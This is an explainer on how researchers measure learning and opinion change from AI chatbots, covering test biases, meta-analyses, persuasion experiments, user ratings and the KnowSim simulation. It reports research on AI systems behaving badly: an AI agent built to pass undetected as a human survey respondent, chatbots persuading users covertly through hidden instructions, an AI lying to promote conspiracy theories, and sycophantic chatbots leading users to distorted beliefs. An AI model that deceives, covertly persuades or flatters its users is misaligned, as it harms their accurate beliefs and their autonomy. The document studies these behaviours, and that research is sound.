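A test with too few hard questions can reverse which group appears to have learned more. Suppose there are 20 questions about gene editing, ordered from easy to hard. After chatting with an AI, half the users can answer the first 16 and the other half only the first 6, an average of 11. Everyone who read a textbook instead can answer the first 9. If the test contains only the 10 easiest questions, the chatbot users score 10 and 6, an average of 8, and the readers appear to have learned more. Self-ratings can hit a ceiling too. This may have happened in the experiment by Eleftheriou and colleagues, where users of the plain chatbot already rated themselves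 near the top of the scale.

The questions may also match one learning method too closely. If they repeat sentences from the textbook, readers can pick the answers they recognise. Contractor and Reyes describe an experiment in which 759 secondary school students in Nigeria were randomly assigned either to practise English with a chatbot or to a group without AI. The experiment's total score included AI and digital skills that the programme had taught directly. Contractor and Reyes left this score out of their comparison of studies because the other group had no such lessons. The chatbot group still scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English and 0.21 higher on the school's regular exam. The exam result is especially useful because the exam wasn't designed around the chatbot.

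Few studies include such a check. *Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights*, a commentary on two recent meta-analyses, found that only 12 percent of the included studies used standardised achievement tests and 10 percent used real-life outcomes such as course grades. These broader measures can miss learning, since someone could learn a lot about CRISPR in half an hour without changing her biology grade.

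A test before the conversation can also teach people something or show them what to look for. A chatbot user who remembers a question about guide RNA can ask the chatbot, while a reader has to find the answer in the text, so the same pretest may help one group more than the other. Researchers can check this by giving the pretest to a random half of each group. With random assignment and enough people, they can also leave out the pretest and compare the final scores.

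Test scores also depend on effort. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Justin Sulik estimates that 5 to 10 percent of online data is junk, depending on the platform, and blames careless people more than bots. Someone who clicks at random gets about 25 percent on questions with four options. Suppose 20 percent of the chatbot group and 5 percent of the readers click at random, perhaps because losing the chatbot annoyed some people, and everyone else scores 60 percent. The chatbot group will average 53 percent and the readers about 58, even though the method made no difference to what anyone knew. That gap is as large as the effect of AI that Contractor and Reyes measured after a week.

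Testing too soon can favour a method whose effects fade. Cardoso-Silva (2026), in *The Wrong Test*, cites a study by Akgun and Toker in which an advantage on immediate tasks had disappeared three weeks later.

Cardoso-Silva also argues that tests taken alone can miss a more lasting benefit, which is being better prepared to learn the next thing. The argument draws on work by Bransford and Schwartz, who asked ten- and eleven-year-olds and college students to plan how to save the bald eagle. Neither group produced an adequate plan. But when asked what they would need to find out, the children asked things like how big eagles are, while the college students asked about ecosystems and past threats. Scoring only the plans would have missed this difference. To look for this kind of benefit after participants have had a conversation about gene editing, a researcher could give them all a new text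 on a related subject and test what they learn from it.

### When an AI takes the test

Participants in online studies may also have help answering, or may not be people. According to the abstract in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent to answer surveys and concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human. The Association for Psychological Science reports that the agent imitates mouse movements, hesitations and typing errors.

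This shows that an AI can complete a survey undetected, but not how often this happens. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a 2026 study that flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16 percent of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The study's detection tool had earlier correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. The survey company Prolific made the tool and paid for the study, and Westwood objects that outside researchers can't check it.

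Zhang and colleagues found higher rates in another 2026 study. Verified humans failed its AI-detection tests about 2 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent of respondents on Prolific, 10 percent on CloudResearch and 40 percent on Mechanical Turk. If AI agents always fail these tests and real people fail 2 percent of the time, about 4, 8 and 39 percent of the respondents were AI agents. The true shares would be higher if some agents pass, and lower if ordinary participants fail more often than the verified humans did. Both studies suggest avoiding Mechanical Turk.

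In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish an AI agent completing a survey from a person using AI to help with some answers. They also complain that Westwood hasn't released the agent's code. Two of the five have worked for or advised Prolific, and the journal rejected their reply, but the distinction matters for tests of knowledge. A person can copy a question into ChatGPT without any special software, and a tool that looks for automated agents may miss this. In Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, many participants used AI even when told not to.

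If equal shares of both groups use AI to cheat on the test, the difference between the groups shrinks. Suppose the groups would average 60 and 50 percent without help, and a fifth of each cheats and scores 95. The averages become 67 and 59, so the gap falls from 10 points to 8. If only the chatbot group cheats, perhaps because they still have the chatbot open, the test can show a gain that isn't real. Supervised tests make cheating harder.

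The table separates what each problem does when it affects both groups equally from how it can favour one of them.

| Problem | If both groups are equally affected | How it can favour one group |
|---|---|---|
| Random error, as in short quizzes | The difference is harder to detect but correct on average | It doesn't, unless the choice of questions suits one method |
| Ceiling | The difference shrinks | It hides more of what the group with more top scorers knows |
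| Questions copied from the material | Both scores are too high | Only one group has seen the wording |
| Pretest that teaches | Both scores rise | One group can look up the answers more easily |
| Careless answers | The difference shrinks | One group is more bored or annoyed |
| Testing too soon | Both scores are higher than they would be later | One group forgets faster |
| Answers written by AI | The difference shrinks | One group finds it easier or more natural to use AI |

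### What the meta-analyses mixed together

Pooling many studies reduces random error, but it can't remove a bias that many of them share. A 2025 meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues reported that ChatGPT improved students' academic performance by 0.70 standard deviations. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, argue that the gain probably reflects immediate success on tasks rather than learning. Cardoso-Silva reports that Deng and colleagues noted a limitation in the 51 studies behind their performance estimate: nine allowed ChatGPT during the assessment and only nine clearly prohibited it. The other 33 didn't report which rule they used.

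*Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the original studies, which contained 63 comparisons between students with and without ChatGPT. Fourteen comparisons had no direct measure of learning and often relied on students' ratings of, for example, their own learning, confidence or motivation. These ratings may not have affected the 0.70, because Deng and colleagues analysed several kinds of outcome. For one other comparison, there was too little information to tell whether it measured learning directly. In seven more, the ChatGPT group could use ChatGPT on the final test. In one of these, students translated a text with ChatGPT while the comparison group translated it by hand.

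That left 41 comparisons with a direct measure of learning and no known use of ChatGPT on the test. The ChatGPT group did significantly better in 27 of them and worse in two. But Lawson and colleagues could confirm for only one of those 27 that both groups had similar teaching methods, equal practice with the kind of task on the test, and equal time to learn. In 11, the groups clearly differed in at least one of these ways. The other 15 may have been fair, but there was too little information to tell.

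Weidlich, Gasevic and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in Education*, reached a similar conclusion after checking some of the same studies. Very few of those studies described precisely how students used ChatGPT, explained what the comparison group did, and also used a valid measure of learning. The researchers conclude that the pooled estimate could be too low as well as too high.

Another meta-analysis, by Wang and Fan (2025), reported an even larger effect, 0.87 standard deviations. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* found that the evidence for a benefit disappeared after adjusting for positive results being published more often. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT* reported many errors in the data taken from the original studies. Lawson and colleagues note that the journal retracted Wang and Fan's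 meta-analysis in April 2026.

In a smaller meta-analysis, the result depended heavily on whether students could use AI during the test. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of people learning to program. When students took the test without AI, those who had learned with it scored 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who had learned without it, a difference that could easily be chance. When they could use AI on the test, they scored 0.76 higher. The average across all the studies was 0.14.

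That average mostly reflects how many of the studies allowed AI on the test. It is about what we would get by giving the studies that allowed it a quarter of the weight. Giving them half the weight would raise the average to 0.35 without any change in how much students learned. The comparison is rough because only three studies allowed AI on the test and most of the ten didn't assign students to groups at random.

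Measuring both kinds of performance in the same people avoids comparing different studies. Contractor and Reyes describe an experiment in which 275 people did an exercise with ChatGPT, with another AI tool called Iris, or without AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise than the group without AI, but neither had learned more, as measured by a supervised test without AI. The differences in learning were −0.01 standard deviations for ChatGPT and −0.07 for Iris.

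## Can users tell whether a conversation changed their opinions, and for the better?

Researchers can mark an answer about Cas9 right or wrong, but not an opinion on whether the government should pay everyone a basic income. Researchers who study opinions therefore usually measure how much people's views changed, without judging whether the change was for the better.

Researchers commonly measure opinion change in three ways. They can ask people afterwards whether the chatbot changed their minds, although on political topics people often get even the direction of the change wrong. They can ask for people's opinions before and after the conversation and calculate the difference. People then don't have to judge their own change, but the difference also includes the effect of anything else that moved the ratings. Or researchers can randomly assign some people to chat about something unrelated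 and compare the groups.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, combined the last two methods. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explain why. An AI condensed each answer into one statement, and participants rated how likely it was to be true from 0 to 100. They then discussed the statement with an AI that argued against it, and rated it again. In the second of two experiments, belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, but it also fell by 1.4 points among people who had instead talked with the AI about pets, firefighters or the American medical system.

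The comparison group's ratings probably fell because the analysis included only people whose first rating was at least 50. Someone who wavers around 50 is included if she happens to say 55 but not if she says 45, so the second ratings tend to be lower even if nobody changes her mind. In this study, a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the effect by only about a tenth. The error could be much larger in a study that lasts for months, because the news can also change people's opinions.

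Using a comparison group can still mislead if people drop out. About 5 percent of those who argued with the AI left before the second rating, compared with 2.4 percent of the comparison group. If the AI annoyed the people it failed to convince and they left, it would look more persuasive than it was. Costello and colleagues checked this by assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind, and the estimated effect fell only from about 13 points to 12.5.

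### Changed minds or changed answers

Even with a comparison group, people may say their opinions changed when they don't believe it, because they can easily guess which answer the researchers hope for.

In their first experiment, Costello and colleagues varied the conversation and the ratings to test whether the fall in belief depended on the AI's arguments, its apparent neutrality, the style of the conversation or how they measured belief. The results also give some evidence on whether people were only trying to please the researchers. The table shows the average fall in belief for some versions.

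| Version | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| People knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Study presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| People rated their belief before giving their evidence for it | 10.3 |
| Rated statement left out the person's own evidence | 13.3 |
| AI called the theory false but used no facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

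The second row is limited evidence against demand effects. Telling people what the AI is trying to do is different from telling them that the researchers hope it succeeds, and people in the standard conversation could probably work out the aim without being told. The experiment also couldn't reliably detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the standard effect.

The last row is more convincing. That AI also tried to get people to give up the theory, so those who only wanted to be agreeable had almost as much reason to lower their ratings. If this is right, the wish to please accounts for at most about 4 of the 11 points. The argument could fail if people want a respectable reason before they give the answer they think is wanted, because only the other versions gave them one.

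*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that belief in conspiracies also fell when participants thought the AI was a human. This suggests that the effect does not depend on people deferring to an AI because they think it is neutral.

Costello and colleagues asked people whose ratings had fallen what they had found persuasive. Those whose ratings fell further more often mentioned facts and reasoning, which matches the experimental result. This match does not show that people knew what had changed their minds, because the question was about "the AI's comments", which were mostly facts and arguments, and few people like to say that a friendly tone persuaded them.

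Asking again later is another check, because someone who was only being polite has less reason to repeat the answer after two months. In the original experiments, belief fell by about 20 percent and was still lower two months later (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*). People may want to be consistent with their earlier answers, though, so this doesn't entirely rule out politeness.

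The 2024 results also needed correcting. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026 they updated the archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, with corrected samples of 748 and 1,346 people. The summary still reports a drop in conspiracy beliefs of about 20 percent that lasted two months.

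Other changes of opinion fade faster. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) describe a pilot in which a chatbot secretly presented social media as good for mental health to some users and gave others a balanced account. The two groups' attitudes differed by 0.17 standard deviations at first, 0.10 after three weeks, and 0.03 after about nine weeks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A user who said in the first week that the chatbot had changed her view might have been right then but wrong two months later.

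### Signing a petition without changing your mind

Actions seem harder to fake than ratings. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk with British adults about a real petition on a topic such as facial recognition or the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. In the first experiment, people who talked about the petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who chatted about something neutral, and they gave about 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation. In the second experiment, they were 19.7 points more likely to sign.

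Hackenburg and colleagues also asked people how much they had learned from the conversation. The second experiment tested eight persuasion strategies. The strategies that led people to report more learning also changed their attitudes towards the petition more (r = .85). But reported learning did not predict which strategies got more people to sign (r = −.16), and neither did the change in attitudes (r = .18). The first experiment had similar results across 15 combinations of AI model and instructions.

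The correlation of .85 is weaker support for asking users than it appears, because it compares strategies rather than people. Strategies with higher average learning ratings tended to have larger average effects, but within each strategy, the people who said they learned most may not have been the ones who changed their minds. Both ratings also came from the same questionnaire, so a strategy that made people feel generous towards the AI could have raised both.

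The correlations near zero are uncertain too. With only eight strategies, a correlation of .18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.6 to .8. The strategies also differed little in how many people they got to sign, and judging by the test statistic, roughly a third of that variation was chance. The result for giving people facts about the issue is easier to interpret. This strategy was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures, raising signing by 16 points compared with 20 for the others.

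One reason is that attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already did. Someone who already wanted better conditions for pigs, and signs because an AI asked her to, has acted on her opinion without changing it. She would be right to tell a researcher that the chatbot didn't change her mind, and the researcher would be wrong to treat her signature as evidence that it did.

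The persuader who changes attitudes more sometimes also changes behaviour more. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was better than people at changing attitudes, and better than professional canvassers at getting people to give to charity. So measures of attitudes and behaviour may agree when comparing an AI with a human, even if they disagree when comparing two ways of instructing an AI.

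### Noticing bias

A user who can't tell whether her opinion changed may still notice that a chatbot is trying to change it. In their main experiment, Velez and colleagues gave 3,160 registered voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some voters' chatbots had secret instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had a single conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view.

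| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| "Trying to persuade me" | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |
| Felt biased | 0.12 SD | 1.28 SD |

Each number is a difference from people who used the ordinary chatbot or, for the open conversation, talked about autumn. The open conversation changed opinions roughly ten times as much, and people noticed the attempt to persuade them roughly twelve times as much. On average, then, users could tell which chatbot was more persuasive.

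Users were much less likely to notice the hidden attempt. It added only 0.13 points, on a five-point scale, to their agreement that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. If everyone who noticed moved up by one point, about one user in eight noticed. Many of the others had nothing to notice, because the chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40 percent of users. Trust in the chatbot didn't clearly fall, so a company asking users whether they trusted its product would probably have missed the change in the chatbot's instructions.

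Users may also notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them without knowing whether it worked. Someone may find one chatbot pushy because it failed to convince her, and another fair because it succeeded.

People can even give higher ratings to a chatbot that misleads them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which an AI discussed a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The AI argued either for or against the theory, and could lie. Both versions changed people's beliefs substantially. People whose AI argued for the theory rated the AI as more informative and collaborative, and afterwards reported more trust in AI, than people whose AI argued against it.

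In that study, the mock social media posts people wrote showed a different pattern from their beliefs. The AI that argued against the theory improved the posts a lot, while the AI that promoted it had little effect on them, so the posts alone would have made the misleading AI look almost harmless. Perhaps people who had come to find a conspiracy theory more likely were still reluctant to repeat it in public.

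A chatbot that flatters its users creates a different problem for these measures. Suppose someone is 70 percent sure that school uniforms are a good idea, and after a conversation in which the chatbot praises her reasoning she is 90 percent sure. If asked whether the conversation changed her mind, she can truthfully say no, since she favoured uniforms all along. She probably wouldn't call the chatbot biased either, because it agreed with her. Asking which side she is on would also miss the change. To detect it, a researcher has to ask how sure she is before and after the conversation, and compare the change with that of people who talked about something else.

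### Knowing more, or only feeling surer

Researchers can also test what people know about a debate without deciding who is right. In *Learning Through Dialogue*, Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026) analysed 397 conversations in which 152 people in the United States and India discussed political issues with a chatbot tutor. Before and after each conversation, participants answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence in their understanding.

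When explanations made up more of the chatbot's replies, people's confidence rose more. How often people used words such as "realize" and "understand", which the researchers took as a sign of reflection, accounted for part of this link. But the overall link between explanations and knowledge gain was slightly negative and could easily be due to chance.

Furniturewala and colleagues report that the indirect link from explanations through engagement to knowledge is also negative (z = −2.25). On these figures, that route went with smaller gains in knowledge, yet they conclude that explanations help people learn by engaging them more. The researchers did not randomly vary how much the chatbot explained, so it may have explained more to people who were struggling. The results still suggest that a user's growing confidence is a poor sign that she knows more about an issue.

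The test measured political knowledge narrowly. One question asked which aspect of President Biden's environmental policy "has been deemed contradictory". A person needs to know what certain news articles said to answer it, but doesn't need to be able to judge the policy. The chatbot had those articles and a list of the key points, so it could steer the conversation towards what the test covered.

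Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, used open-ended questions instead of multiple-choice ones. At GESIS, a German social science institute, they asked 194 people to list arguments for and against a statement such as "Bottled water should be banned". People then researched the statement with either a chatbot or a search engine, listed arguments again and explained their own position. The researchers counted the new arguments in the second list and scored the explanations from 0 to 4 for coherence and for whether they considered more than one perspective.

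| | Chatbot | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| New arguments | 2.77 | 2.58 |
| Reasoning (0–4) | 2.82 | 2.85 |
| Self-rated learning (1–5) | 3.85 | 3.88 |
| Certainty about opinion (1–5) | 4.37 | 4.36 |
| Opinion unchanged | 66% | 68% |

Self-reports and test results agree here, since neither shows a clear difference between the tools. This is only modest support for self-reports, because a question that always got the same answer would also have agreed with the tests. The comparison is also imprecise. Judging by the standard errors, chatbot users may have come up with between 0.4 fewer and 0.8 more new arguments.

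Participants may have already known some of the arguments counted as new. Most didn't repeat what they had written the first time, so someone who already knew five arguments could list two before the research and three others after it. A third group that did no research in between would show how many "new" arguments appear just because people answer twice.

The study shows why a change of opinion is a poor measure of learning. About two thirds of people kept the same position on a seven-point scale, yet the average rating for learning was close to 4 out of 5. Someone can, for example, learn three good arguments against school uniforms and still support uniforms.

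### What would count as a better opinion?

People who change their minds nearly always think the change was for the better, because anyone who thought their new opinion was less accurate would have a reason to return to the old one. Asking users "Did the chatbot improve your opinion?" therefore adds almost nothing to asking "Did it change your opinion?", and someone misled by a persuasive AI can answer yes to both. To judge whether an opinion improved, researchers need criteria that don't depend on whether the person likes the result.

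The most obvious criterion for whether an opinion improved is accuracy on checkable facts. Conspiracy theories are a favourable case because most are false, and a fact-checker rated 127 of 128 AI claims from a sample of the 2024 conversations as true. Even so, average belief in the later experiment fell from 81 to 66, and someone whose belief fell that much is less wrong but still thinks the theory is probably true. Only 23 percent of those who started above 50 ended below it.

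Opinions about policy depend partly on values and partly on factual beliefs. In the social media pilot, people whose chatbot praised social media became less likely to agree that scientists consider it harmful. This effect lasted longer than most of the others. If the research is mixed, as the balanced chatbot's instructions described it, the one-sided chatbot may have made this belief more accurate, even though it was told to leave out the harms. Users could report that they had changed their minds about what scientists think, but not whether their new belief was more accurate.

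The direction of the average change in opinion doesn't show whether people's views improved either. In the open conversation about basic income, people who had supported it moved against it by 0.42 standard deviations, and people who had opposed it moved towards it by 0.22. They can't all have moved closer to the right answer if the right answer is a firm yes or a firm no. But if both groups had previously heard mostly their own side, all of them may have ended up with more reasonable views.

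A second criterion is calibration, which is how well a person's confidence matches how often she is right. Her own report is the natural measure of her confidence, but a researcher has to check her answers to find out how often she is right. If an opinion can't be marked right or wrong, the researcher can only test calibration indirectly, by asking factual questions that bear on the opinion and how confident she is in each answer. For basic income, the questions could include what happened to employment in trials that gave people money. If a conversation makes her surer about the policy while her answers to such questions stay the same, she has probably become overconfident.

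The third criterion is whether the user can state the case for the other side. The researcher doesn't have to decide who is right, and the user can meet the criterion without changing her opinion. The lists that Yu and colleagues collected come close to measuring this, but the score adds up arguments for and against. A user who found three more reasons for her own view would get the same score as one who found three reasons to doubt it. Counting only the arguments against the user's position would separate them. In a harder test, the user would write the best case for the other side, and researchers would mix it with texts by people who really hold that view and ask its supporters which texts they find convincing.

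A user can report some of what these criteria require:

| Criterion | What a user can report | What needs a test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Which claims she now believes | Whether they are true |
| Calibration | How sure she is | How often she is right when she is that sure |
| The opposing case | Whether she came across arguments she hadn't heard | Whether people on the other side would accept her version |

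The user's report is probably least reliable in the last row. After reading a fluent summary of the other side's view, she may wrongly feel that she could explain it, just as people wrongly feel that they could explain how a zip works.

The criteria can also conflict, because someone who hears the best case for a false theory may get better at stating it and also come to believe it. In the experiments where the AI promoted conspiracy theories, a later correction reversed the effect, so part of the damage may come from hearing only one side. A researcher could therefore show people the strongest opposing arguments after the conversation and measure their opinion again. People who switch back had probably been repeating the last thing they heard. Those who keep their new opinion may have good reasons for it or may have stopped listening, and their answers to the factual questions would help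 to tell which.

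## What can ratings and chat logs show in everyday use?

Most people who learn from a chatbot never take part in an experiment, so nobody tests what they learned or compares them with a group assigned to use a textbook. The companies that run chatbots instead have users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, satisfaction scores, answers to occasional surveys, and conversations.

Ratings and chat logs don't measure what users learned, and they rarely even contain users' own reports of learning. A thumbs-up can mean that the chatbot explained gene editing well, or that it wrote a good birthday poem. A log shows what someone typed while the chatbot was available, so a student who types a correct account of how Cas9 finds its target may have understood it or copied it from the chatbot's reply.

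Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Suppose users are happy with 8,000 of 10,000 conversations and annoyed by the other 2,000. If they rate 2 percent of the conversations they liked and 10 percent of those that annoyed them, the company receives 160 thumbs up and 200 thumbs down. Its approval rate is then 44 percent, although users were happy with 80 percent of the conversations.

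The 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT* avoided this problem by using software to judge from users' next messages whether they were satisfied. By mid-2025, positive follow-ups were more than four times as common as negative ones, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). But human raters barely agreed with each other about the quality of an interaction (κ = 0.13, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), as Thoughtful Technologist notes in a critique of the study, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*. If two raters would agree on 60 percent of conversations by chance, a κ of 0.13 would mean they agreed on about 65 percent.

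Even a perfect measure of users' satisfaction would not show whether they had learned anything. A user may write "thanks, that makes sense" after accepting a wrong explanation, or be annoyed after finding out that her essay rests on a mistake.

Logs are better evidence of what people use chatbots for. The Decoder's *Students delegate higher-level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds* describes an analysis of 574,740 academic conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The analysis shows what students asked for, but not what they could do afterwards. In its *Economic Index June 2026 report*, Anthropic acknowledges that it had been unable to see Claude's impact outside user sessions, and describes a user survey it started in April 2026 to help fill that gap.

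### Do people who learn more give higher ratings?

Checking whether ratings follow learning requires ratings and test scores from the same people. Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWSIM*, collected both for 372 of the 705 conversations in a dataset called KnowChat. In these 372, 124 paid online participants worked on competition mathematics problems. The rest were about professional topics and had no tests. A ten-question screening test sorted people into novice, intermediate and advanced groups.

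Each person then had three conversations, each about a different problem and with a different chatbot. In one experiment, the chatbots differed in teaching strategy: one adapted to the learner, one explained everything at length, and one asked guiding questions. In the other experiment, they ran on different AI models. Participants took a test before each conversation and another after it, then rated the chatbot.

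Across 123 participants, the rating of interaction quality correlated at −0.27 with measured gain. When two participants were compared, the one who gave the higher rating had gained more only about four times in ten. Lee and colleagues conclude that such ratings can't replace measures of learning. These data support that conclusion, but they are weaker evidence that people prefer chatbots that teach them less.

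One reason for caution is that no question covered how much participants had learned. They rated "the overall quality of your interaction with the assistant", and the top answer described the assistant as effective and a pleasure to use. They also rated how well the explanations fitted their level, and those ratings correlated at −0.19 with gain. Participants' own estimates of their learning might have matched gain more closely.

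There was also little learning to detect. The researchers calculated each gain as a share of the marks a person had missed on the first test, so going from 4 to 7 out of 10 would count as 0.50. The average gain was only about 0.05.

| | Strategy experiment: rating (1–10) | Gain | Model experiment: rating (1–10) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 4.15 | 0.12 | 5.83 | 0.02 |
| Intermediate | 5.26 | 0.10 | 6.22 | 0.17 |
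| Advanced | 6.05 | 0.04 | 7.05 | −0.15 |

Prior knowledge might explain why the correlation is negative. In both experiments, advanced users gave the highest ratings and had the smallest gains, which would produce a negative correlation overall even if ratings and gains were unrelated within each group. With gains this small, much of the difference between people is probably noise, but noise doesn't explain the negative correlation.

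Within the groups, the correlations were −0.21 for novices, −0.36 for intermediate users and −0.06 for advanced users. Their average, about −0.19, is only just distinguishable from zero. Lee and colleagues argue that the result can't be due to advanced users having little left to learn, because it also appears in the other two groups. But first-test scores also vary within each group, and an intermediate user who scores unusually well has less room to improve and may also find the chatbot easier to work with.

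The researchers divided each person's change in score by the number of marks that person could still have gained, which makes this worse. Someone who drops from 8 to 6 out of 10 gets a gain of −1, while someone who drops from 2 to 0 gets −0.25. A few unlucky answers from people who started with high scores can therefore have a large effect on the results.

The order of the test and the rating probably doesn't explain the negative correlation. People rated the chatbot after the second test, so those who noticed they had done badly could have blamed the chatbot and rated it lower, which would have made ratings and gains agree more. In everyday use, people usually rate a chatbot without taking a test first, so ratings and gains could agree even less.

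The correlation also compares people rather than chatbots. Lee and colleagues write that users tended to gain less in higher-rated sessions, but some people may give higher ratings to everything. A company choosing between two chatbots needs to know whether the same person gives a higher rating to the one that taught them more. KnowChat could help answer this because each participant used three chatbots.

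### Replacing the learner with a simulation

Lee and colleagues collected these conversations to check KnowSim, a program that simulates a person learning from a chatbot. KnowSim first maps the ideas someone needs in order to understand an answer, usually 10 to 30, and which ideas depend on others. It gives the simulated learner a level for each idea, from 0 (unaware) through 1 (struggling) and 2 (partial understanding) to 3 (knows it well). A novice starts out unaware of half the ideas and knows a tenth of them well.

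One language model writes the learner's messages. After each reply from the chatbot, a language model labels each idea as explained well, only mentioned, or left out. A good explanation raises the learner's level on that idea by one step, while a mention can only raise it from 0 to 1. The learner can make only limited progress on an idea until she understands the ideas it depends on, and she makes less progress when a reply covers too much at once. She forgets nothing during the conversation. Her knowledge gain is the total number of steps by which her levels have risen.

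Suppose a learner knows well that DNA is a sequence of letters, but has never heard of guide RNA or of how Cas9 finds its target. The chatbot explains both ideas well in two successive replies. If we ignore overload, the first reply raises her knowledge of both from 0 to 1. The second raises her knowledge of guide RNA to 2, but her knowledge of Cas9 stays at 1 because she was still struggling with guide RNA. Her total gain is 3.

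This estimate assumes that a good explanation produces learning in anyone who is ready for it. In the simulation, the learner's own reasoning never raises her level directly, and it adds to her mental load. A well-aimed question from the chatbot does count towards the estimate, but the simulation can't show whether the learner would do better by working out the answer than by reading it. Nothing obvious in KnowSim would predict the Chilean result either, where students wrote worse explanations after getting a text from a chatbot than after reading it directly.

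To validate the simulation, Lee and colleagues took pairs of chatbots that real people had scored at least somewhat differently and checked whether KnowSim ranked them in the same order as people had. It did so in 27 of 37 comparisons in mathematics (73 percent) and 26 of 35 on professional topics (74 percent), whereas guessing would get about half right. For novices in mathematics it was right all 13 times, but for intermediate users it did no better than guessing.

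These comparisons combined test results with people's ratings of interaction quality, how well the explanations fitted, and how overloaded they felt, and most weren't about learning. For measured gains alone, agreement was 75 percent, and the totals imply that this covers at most 12 comparisons. Guessing would match that rate or better at least 7 percent of the time.

Tracking the learner's knowledge also did little to improve predictions of quality ratings. KnowSim got 77 percent of 22 comparisons right. A simpler simulation, which had a user profile and the same kind of starting knowledge but never updated that knowledge, got 73 percent right, a difference of one comparison.

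A developer could reasonably use KnowSim to narrow down a long list of chatbots before testing the best ones on people. Lee and colleagues warn against using it as a substitute for human studies. KnowSim leaves out most of the effects of boredom and frustration on learners, and it can't measure any learning that isn't on the map.

### Thumbs up for a false belief

Ratings can also be high when a conversation has probably left the user worse informed. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to look for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. For example, the chatbot might agree that a user's colleagues were spying on them, or write messages that the user sent to a partner and later regretted.

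In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, about 1 in 2,000 contained signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. To see how users rated such conversations, the researchers analysed more than 500,000 others that had received a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share of thumbs up was above average for conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion and for those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where users had acted against their own values on the chatbot's advice.

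The low ratings in that last group partly result from how the conversations were selected, because the researchers often identified them by users' expressions of regret. People who had adopted a false belief mostly continued to believe it, so they had no reason to complain. Many of these chatbots had also flattered users by endorsing what they already thought.

Sharma and colleagues used an AI model to judge from each conversation whether a belief was distorted and whether the user had adopted it. They didn't test anyone's knowledge. They report that the model's risk ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale had only four levels, from none to severe. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The users who rated replies were also self-selected, and nobody knows how they would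 have rated more accurate ones.

The study therefore supports only the conclusion that a thumbs-up is not evidence that a user's beliefs became more accurate. Such conversations are rare, so the study provides little evidence about ratings of ordinary ones, such as one in which a student asks about gene editing.

### When thousands of users say that AI helps

Researchers can at least use large surveys to ask about something close to learning. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 2,605 chatbot users whether chatbots help or hurt "how informed you are". Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that 17 percent said chatbots help a lot, 41 percent said they help a little, 32 percent said they neither help nor hurt, and 10 percent said they hurt.

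These users came from a sample that Pew designed to represent all American adults, unlike the people who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Their answers probably reflect more than a general liking for AI, since 74 percent said chatbots made no difference to their happiness and 22 percent said chatbots hurt their creativity.

Still, this is a change question, and it covers months or years in which people might otherwise have used search engines or newspapers. Some may have meant only that they often look things up with a chatbot, since 86 percent of users search for information this way. The survey is good evidence that most American users think chatbots keep them at least a little better informed, but not that they are right or that they understand any subject better.

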